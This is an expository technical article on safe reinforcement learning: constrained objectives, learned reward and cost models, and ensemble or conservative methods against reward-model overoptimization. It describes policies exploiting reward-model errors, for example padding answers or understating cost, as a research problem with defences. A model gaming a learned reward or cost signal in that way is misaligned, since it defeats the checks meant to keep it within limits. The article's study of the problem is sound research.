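# Reward-model ensembles and conservative objectives for keeping learned policies within constraints, and where they fail

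## Learned costs, constraints and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses an action in each situation, or state, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. Many tasks have requirements besides high reward. A delivery robot should arrive quickly without hitting anyone, and a chatbot should be useful without explaining how to poison someone. Safe reinforcement learning represents these additional requirements with a second number, the cost, and limits how much of it the policy may accumulate.

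Keeping a policy within constraints is an optimisation problem when engineers can measure reward and cost directly, but often they can't. Nobody has a formula for how helpful or harmful an answer is, so developers train a neural network to predict human judgements and use its scores instead. Training a policy on those scores reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the network scores wrongly, so the policy's predicted cost can stay under the limit while its true cost exceeds it. Researchers have developed two families of defence. Ensemble methods train several networks to make the same prediction and penalise disagreement among them. Conservative objectives build caution into the training loss and don't need an ensemble.

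### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process: a set of states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward and a cost for every step. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use it for hazards such as wear on a robot's components. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_C(\pi)$ for the total cost, with later steps usually counting a little less than earlier ones. The problem is

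$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. Both totals are averages over many runs. A policy that does no harm in 99 runs and incurs a cost of 100 in the next has an expected cost of 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, who brought this framework to language models, started from the stricter demand that every single response be harmless and retreated to the average because the strict version is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning.

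The most common way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ itself. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe training of several agents at once, gives the standard adjustment:

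$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25 and the policy currently averages a cost of 40. The multiplier goes up by $15\eta$, and in the next round each unit of cost takes more away from the objective. Once the average falls below 25 the multiplier starts to come down again. It stops at zero, because a negative weight would pay the policy for doing harm.

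This rule reacts late because the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses. It keeps climbing while the cost is over the limit and stays high well after the cost has come back down. Stooke and colleagues recorded a simulated robot whose cost and multiplier both oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the excess and its rate of change, as an industrial controller does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still count oscillation and frequent violations among the weaknesses of both the classical and the improved rule. A policy can therefore break its limit during training even when every cost measurement is correct.

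The algorithm also needs a value for $J_C$. It can run the policy and add up the costs, or it can use a critic, a network that predicts future totals. Given a state and an action, a cost critic predicts the total cost that will follow if the policy continues from there, and a reward critic does the same for reward. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), for example, the policy and the two critics are three separate small networks. Critics usually learn partly from their own output, because the target for one step is the cost just incurred plus the critic's prediction for the next step. This saves a great deal of data, but an error at one state spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

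### Learning a score from comparisons

A critic adds up costs that a separate function assigns to individual steps or outputs. In a simulator, a programmer can write this function by hand, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to each collision. For language models, developers mostly train it. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a calibrated score, so the training data are pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, where an annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$.

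The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. With a score gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The cost model can use the same loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better".

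The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. This is mostly harmless for a reward but awkward for a cost, because a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues set the zero by having annotators also label each response safe or harmful, but ranking data can still move a score across it. In a toy calculation in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), an answer is labeled safe, but annotators consistently rank it as more harmful than a very safe alternative. With about five responses, the comparisons outweigh the label and the best-fitting cost for that answer is about +0.1, on the unsafe side. The error in this example is a cautious one, since it treats an answer labeled safe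 as unsafe.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, measured over the pairs in the dataset. When the model does fit and the network is flexible enough, training recovers the right probabilities for those pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs outside the dataset, which a policy constantly produces during training.

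How much this matters depends on whether training is online or offline. In online training, the algorithm observes the results of the policy's actions, so a mistaken estimate of an attractive action gets corrected once the policy has tried it. In offline training, the algorithm has only a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and costs from another policy. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare and the power grid as settings where a constraint has to hold and experimenting on the live system isn't practical. The algorithm must estimate a new policy's costs from the old log, a step they describe as highly unstable.

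Language-model training usually falls in between. The policy generates new answers throughout training, but a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons scores them. Unless developers collect new labels, these answers add no information about what people prefer.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each with a random error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring answer is the one with the highest error, so its score is about 2.5 too high on average. With 10 answers, it would be about 1.5 too high. Selection alone causes this overestimate, since the reward model has no systematic bias and the policy has not learned to exploit it.

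When the answers do differ in quality, the gain from selection splits between quality and luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score equal to true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Of any rise in the selected score, the share that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

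If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is real. Under these assumptions, stronger selection still improves quality, so this kind of noise can't explain why a policy gets worse as its score goes up.

That requires the link between score and quality to weaken in the region the policy is moving towards. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then pushes the policy to lengths at which longer is no longer better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

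The same thing happens with costs, in the opposite direction. A policy that minimises a noisy cost estimate favours actions whose cost the critic understates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the known inequality that, even if the noise averages zero for each action, the expected minimum of the noisy estimates is at or below the true minimum. Since the critic trains on its own predictions, this underestimate can build up from one state to the next.

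### The gold-model experiments

Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Observing it requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human labels in that quantity are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how much the policy had actually improved.

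They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. As a measure of how far either method had moved the policy they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is the average log-ratio between the probability the new policy gives its outputs and the probability the old one gave them. With $D$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

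$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(\alpha - \beta D), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(\alpha - \beta \log D).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score at first rises almost in step with the proxy score, then falls. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $D = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance, where the proxy score is higher than it was at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so a later and higher peak. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The paper attributes most of the downturn to proxies scoring outputs unlike their training data, and the steady loss contained in $\alpha$ to noise.

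It is unclear how far this carries over to people. The gold model is itself a language model with the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues concede that this similarity may make the synthetic setting unrepresentative. The setting also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Its labels are noiseless, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, using open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters as policy and proxies, and also found overoptimization.

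A much newer replication changes the scale and adds a rule for how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and they vary the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. Their theory puts the best achievable gain in true reward at roughly

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

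where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. While $K$ is below $\log M$, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons can teach. Beyond that point, further movement risks selecting for the proxy's errors. The practical consequence is sobering: ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The measured peaks fit the predicted curve closely ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99), though for the smallest proxies a plain $\log M$ fitted just as well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule is still untested in full reinforcement learning. It is also untested with human labels.

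### Caution has a sign

If selection favours flattering errors, a natural response is to act on a deliberately unflattering estimate wherever the estimate is uncertain. This is pessimism, and its direction depends on the quantity. For reward, caution means a lower bound, such as the lowest score that any ensemble member gives. For cost it means an upper bound, such as the average prediction plus a multiple of the spread. Schematically, with $\mu$ for the estimate, $u$ for its uncertainty and $k$ for the degree of caution:

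$$\text{reward:}\ \ \mu_R - k\,u_R, \qquad\qquad \text{cost:}\ \ \mu_C + k\,u_C.$$

Lowering uncertain reward estimates and raising uncertain cost estimates both reduce the combined score $R - \lambda C$, making uncertain actions less attractive. Taking the lowest of several estimates is conservative for reward but tends to underestimate cost, so this technique should not be applied to costs unchanged.

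Errors in reward and cost estimates also have different effects. Reward matters mainly through how it ranks actions. If a reward critic overstates the value of every action by 5, the policy still prefers the same actions. The error does harm only when it changes the ranking or stretches the scale, which changes how much reward offsets a unit of cost. Cost is compared with a fixed limit, so an error can matter even if the ranking of actions is correct. If the limit is 25 and a policy's true expected cost is 30, an estimate of 24 would permit a policy that violates the constraint.

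The multiplier then makes the violation worse. It should rise because the true cost exceeds the limit by 5, but it falls because the estimate is 1 below the limit. The next update penalises cost less, and the policy moves further over the limit. Wu and colleagues make the general point that even a small error moves the multiplier the wrong way if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. An overstated cost does this too, but the result is lost reward and an unnecessarily conservative policy.

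If the environment returns true costs, the algorithm can update the multiplier from observed costs, so errors in the critic affect only the policy update. This partial safeguard is lost when a learned model produces the costs, as it does for harmful text, because the observed costs then contain the model's errors.

### Three kinds of shift

Most of the errors that matter come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs people use it on. The term covers at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

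**The policy moves during training.** A reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy, so it ends up scoring text unlike its training data. This is the shift in the gold-model experiments. It grows with optimisation, which moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Developers can slow the shift by holding the policy near its starting point, or they can collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds should raise the final true score by an amount proportional to $\log k$, assuming the curve keeps its shape from round to round. Retraining would not remove the loss due to plain noise.

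**The deployment environment differs.** A policy's expected cost, $J_C$, depends on the environment. With a limit of 25, a robot might have a true expected cost of 20 on dry floors and 35 on wet ones. The same policy exceeds the same limit on wet floors because the transition probabilities in $J_C$ have changed. More data from dry floors would only make the estimate of the dry-floor cost more precise.

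**The dataset contains few dangerous cases.** A log from careful drivers, for example, includes few crashes, so a cost critic trained on it has little evidence about the consequences of braking late. Its predictions are extrapolated from similar but uneventful driving and tend to be too low. Chemingui and colleagues note that the error of an offline method depends on how well the data cover what the best policy would do. With good coverage, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Without it, a longer log of the same careful driving may not help. Underestimating the cost of late braking does no harm as long as the new policy drives like the drivers in the log. However, training for more reward favours departures from their behaviour, especially actions like late braking that save time and have a low predicted cost.

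## Why use ensembles to score language-model outputs

When a reward model scores an answer unlike anything in its training data, the score is an extrapolation, but it looks the same as a well-founded score. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same comparisons and changes only the random seed. All five learn to fit the training pairs, so they give similar scores to answers like those in the pairs. For answers far from the pairs, the data no longer determine the scores, which depend partly on the seed. Disagreement among the five therefore suggests that the policy has moved beyond the data. If the policy finds an answer that one model overrates by accident, the other four will probably score it lower.

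Averaging the five scores helps. In the earlier example of 100 equally good answers, the top-scoring answer's score was about 2.5 too high. If five reward models make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, and the top score is only about 1.1 too high. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

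Coste and colleagues also argue that ensembles are easier to build than larger reward models. A larger reward model also resists overoptimization, but it requires a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble requires only several fine-tuning runs on an existing one. Training five models and keeping the best is difficult because validation loss may not identify it. In their experiment, the reward model with the worst validation loss did not suffer overoptimization, while others with better losses did. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar case in which the reward model that was less accurate on unfamiliar summaries was the better of two guides for best-of-n sampling.

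### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of an ensemble into one reward. With $\mu$ for the average score, they are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \mu, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \mu - w\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \mu)^2.$$

They call the second rule worst-case optimization and the third uncertainty-weighted optimization. The third subtracts a multiple $w$ of the variance, so an answer loses more reward the more the members disagree about it. The rules can rank the same answers differently, as three made-up answers show:

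| Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −2 | 0.40 | −2.00 | −0.32 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the members' scores relies on their errors roughly cancelling. Coste and colleagues don't class this method as conservative, because one member that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average, and the policy can learn to produce more answers of that kind.

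Taking the minimum requires a weaker assumption, that at least one member doesn't overrate each answer. If that holds, the combined reward never exceeds the true reward, however wrong the other members are. The drawback, shown in the second row, is that a single low score determines the combined reward even if the other four are right.

The variance penalty treats disagreement as a sign of error. It is the only one of the three rules that ranks the unanimous answer highest. It also penalises an unusually high score as much as an unusually low one, which is why the first answer gets 0.88, below every member's score for it.

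Coste and colleagues list having no coefficient to tune as an advantage of the minimum, but the size of the ensemble acts as one. If the members' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 below the true value, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Lowering every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change how the answers compare. But the minimum drops further for answers on which the members' scores vary more, and a larger ensemble increases this extra drop.

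Constant offsets between models' scores can also distort the minimum and the variance, though not how the mean ranks answers. These offsets arise because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores from the same model. If one model's scores all lie well below the others', the minimum always returns that model's score, and the ensemble acts as a single reward model. Developers can prevent this by subtracting each model's average score on a common set of answers from its scores. If the models also differ in scale, developers need to correct for that too.

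### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a version of the gold-model setup. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled each pair. The researchers used both the original labels and a version with 25% of them flipped. They trained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each, and repeated the main comparisons with proxies of 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final scoring layer, so the ensemble was about as uniform as one could build.

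The first test was best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. The ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimisation, but optimising the minimum or using the variance penalty did not.

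These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so the win rates in the same paper are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the answer chosen by the ensemble beat the one chosen by a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty. At this size, most of the gain on individual prompts came from pooling five models, and the two conservative rules added little beyond that.

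Conservative objectives mattered more when the policy itself was trained. Coste and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score won 56% of comparisons against policies trained on a single reward model, and the policy trained with the variance penalty won 63%. With the smallest reward models, the figures were 51% and 59%. The standard deviations are around 3 or 4 points, so neither gap is overwhelming, but the penalty did better in both cases. Without the penalty, PPO moved the policy towards answers on which the ensemble members disagreed, which may explain the gaps. In the noisy runs, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but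 only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

In PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance made overoptimization milder than with a single reward model, but did not stop it. Coste and colleagues then added a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, where training starts. With either conservative rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization, with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy ended up considerably worse. When they extended the noisy runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the ensemble-trained policies stayed close to their best scores. So in these experiments, the ensemble's main benefit was that a much smaller KL penalty was enough to prevent overoptimization.

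The exact settings mattered little. Four members did noticeably better than three, five did about as well as four, and a wide range of values for $w$ worked. Flipping 35% of the labels did not change the overall result.

In one sample from the paper, the prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model names Seattle-Tacoma, then repeats for a long paragraph that it is a major hub. The policies trained on the minimum and on the variance penalty also name it, without the repetition, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One prompt proves little, but some member of an ensemble may give repetitive text a low score, whereas five small models trained on the same data may all score a wrong distance as highly as a right one.

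These results date from 2023 and come from experiments that used policies of 1.4 billion parameters, a model in place of human judges, and preference data collected once before training. Coste and colleagues asked for replications with larger models and other datasets. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) still uses all three rules, with five reward models each, as baselines for a different method.

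### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues took the mean and the minimum from general optimization theory, and the variance penalty from work on offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Their experiment gives no theoretical reason to prefer one of the three. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single expression. They start by treating the reward for an answer as a probability distribution $p(r)$ instead of a single number. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability.

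Now imagine an opponent who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ in order to make the answer look bad, but who pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the constant in the gold-score curves.) The effective reward is what remains after the opponent's best move:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \bigl\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\bigr\}.$$

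To solve this, define $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and a tilted distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting these into the expression in braces turns it into

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the opponent's best choice is $Q = Q^*$. This leaves

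$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ costs too much and the effective reward is the mean. If $\beta$ approaches zero, changes are free, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. Between the two, the formula expands into a series:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

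where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance penalty, with $w = 1/(2\beta)$. For any other distribution, stopping after the second term is an approximation, or truncation.

The approximation can be poor. Take an ensemble of ten in which eight members score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, so that the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. At $\beta = 1$,

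$$\tilde r = -\log\bigl(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{2}\bigr) \approx -0.46.$$

The opponent has raised the probability of the low score from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for this change gives a total of −0.46. The truncated formula gives $1.2 - 1.28 = -0.08$, which is not cautious enough because the variance does not distinguish high outliers from low ones.

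| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Truncated formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −126.80 |

At $\beta = 0.25$ the error is in the opposite direction. The truncated value of −3.92 is lower than any member's score, and no reweighting of the ten scores could average below −2. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw themselves.

The last row matters in practice because 0.01 is the KL weight that worked for Coste and colleagues. The simplest version of the theory uses a single $\beta$ as both the weight on the KL penalty and the weight on the opponent's penalty, so $w$ doesn't need tuning. At $\beta = 0.01$, $w$ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n sampling. The exact formula at the same $\beta$ gives practically the minimum score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues say the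 two uses of $\beta$ are distinct and need not share a value. With KL weights this small, they probably shouldn't share one if the developer uses the truncated formula.

Small ensembles also estimate variance imprecisely. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $m$ members is about $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. A policy tries many answers during training, so it can find some that five models happen to overrate by similar amounts, and the penalty will do little to discourage them. The later terms of the series are even harder to estimate, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the truncated formula as the default for small ensembles, despite its flaw. When applied to a few sampled scores, the exact formula tends to be too high on average, and at small $\beta$ a single low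 score dominates it.

The same theory can also justify optimism. If one treats the reward as unknown, with no opponent, a standard Bayesian derivation gives $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which rewards uncertainty. In the example with $\beta = 1$, this comes to 1.78, well above the mean of 1.2. The case for pessimism therefore rests on optimisation's tendency to select overrated answers, which the opponent represents, and not on uncertainty alone.

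Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation rather than an experiment, and they note that it works only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. Ordinary preference labels make this harder because a comparison that annotators would decide 51% to 49% can get the same label as one they would decide 99% to 1%. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training with a loss that uses it, such as the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome).

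### Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory of one, and all five must score every new answer during training. A developer could use the same memory for one larger reward model instead. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) is one of several papers that try to reduce this memory use and computation.

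The simplest way to reduce an ensemble's computation is for its members to share most of the network. A reward model consists of a large language model, which turns an answer into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, or head, which turns those numbers into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one language model three heads and used the lowest score. With a policy and reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, the three-headed model reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models, and needed one pass over the training data instead of three.

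The result is open to doubt because all the heads work from the same embedding, and no head can recover relevant information that the embedding leaves out. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work on summaries, disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to their errors. They suggest that the more open-ended questions in their own data might explain the better result. They also chose three members for the full ensemble, citing earlier work that found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four, so the full ensemble may have been weak.

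A second approach gives each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two much thinner matrices, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built five members this way on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has.

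The plain version was poor at detecting overoptimization because its members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly as the policy began to change and then leveled off, so it couldn't separate good answers from those of an overoptimized policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that encourages the members to differ. It increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the members' stacked $A$ matrices, which is small when the matrices repeat one another. With this term, the disagreement rose gradually throughout training. Optimizing the mean of this more varied ensemble still led to overoptimization, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented it. Coste and colleagues had also found that optimizing the mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Zhai and colleagues concede that the penalty can also hold the policy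 back from good but unusual answers.

One can dispense with multiple members entirely and estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, a paper from ByteDance and two universities, measure how far an answer's embedding $e$ lies from those in the preference data:

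$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the answers in the training data, $I$ is the identity matrix, $c$ is a small constant, and $b$ sets the overall scale. Suppose that 100 training embeddings of length 1 point in one direction and only one points in a perpendicular direction. With $c = 1$, a new answer in the common direction has an uncertainty of $0.10\,b$ and one in the rare direction $0.71\,b$. Computing this takes one matrix product per answer.

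$U$ bounds the error in the head's weights and is not a probability distribution. Hahami and colleagues describe related Bayesian methods that give the score a normal distribution, so the truncated formula is exact for them. All of these methods take the embedding as given. The proof behind $U$ assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error that $U$ does not include.

Zhang and colleagues compared their measure with small ensembles, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On a summarisation task, their measure rose as the reward model's score drifted away from the gold score. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently, even when two more were added.

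AdvPO also changes how the policy uses the uncertainty. Under the minimum rule, the lowest score can come from different members for different answers, so the reward may be harsher than any single model's. AdvPO instead finds one set of head weights, within the range the data allow, that is worst for the policy's answers as a whole relative to a set of acceptable reference answers. This is provably less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, AdvPO beat a policy trained with three 3-billion-parameter reward models 77% to 20% on summaries and 43% to 30.5% on general dialogue, with the rest ties. It beat a policy trained with a LoRA ensemble by even more. These comparisons did not include an ensemble of 7-billion-parameter reward models, so they show that one large model with an uncertainty estimate can beat several small ones, but not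 that it matches an ensemble of large ones.

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one, so it no longer provides a measure of their disagreement. In WARM (weight averaged reward models), Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, then average their corresponding weights to form one network. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce a network that performs badly, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough that the points between them also perform well.

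The averaged network was about as accurate on unfamiliar summaries as an ensemble whose predictions were averaged. But when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong ones. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model. If a training run learns a feature of the text with probability $p$, averaging predictions gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging network weights gives it one proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.9 when predictions are averaged and 0.81 when network weights are averaged, while a feature that 20% learn has weights of 0.2 and 0.04. Averaging network weights therefore greatly reduces the influence of quirks of individual runs, including memorised mistakes.

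In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the test could not detect that model's biases. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in quality without raising the peak. WARM also did better than a conventional ensemble, but that ensemble had only two members, to save compute, and used their mean score. The experiment doesn't show how WARM compares with a five-member ensemble that uses the minimum score or the variance penalty.

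Under the $p^2$ argument, a feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight after weight averaging, whether it reflects quality or a bias in the data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports such a case. WARM and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation all scored biased answers above unbiased ones. The share of biased answers rose during PPO with all three, and much faster with WARM than with the other two.

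## Why use ensembles to bound the cost of actions

A reward model scores an existing answer, but a cost critic predicts future costs and learns largely from its own predictions. In robot control, where most work on cost critics is done, this makes the estimates too low, and several algorithms train an ensemble of critics to correct them.

### How a cost critic comes to understate cost

Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, each with a true future cost of 20. The critic's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, training moves the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 15.4 on average, but that action's true cost is still 20.

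The critic then uses that low estimate in its training targets. One step earlier, the robot has another ten actions, each of which costs 2 and leads to that state. Ignoring the discount on later steps, each action's true future cost is 22. The critic's target is the observed cost of 2 plus its own prediction of 15.4, so it learns 17.4. More data about this step wouldn't help, because the target is too low. The estimates for the ten actions scatter around 17.4, and the policy again picks the lowest, at about 12.8. One step earlier still, the same process gives an estimate of about 10 for a true cost of 24, so the policy would appear to be well under a limit of 15.

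This problem is milder in real training because the policy also weighs reward and changes gradually. Once the robot has tried an action, the observed costs help by raising the critic's estimate for it. But the policy then moves to the action whose cost the critic now underestimates most.

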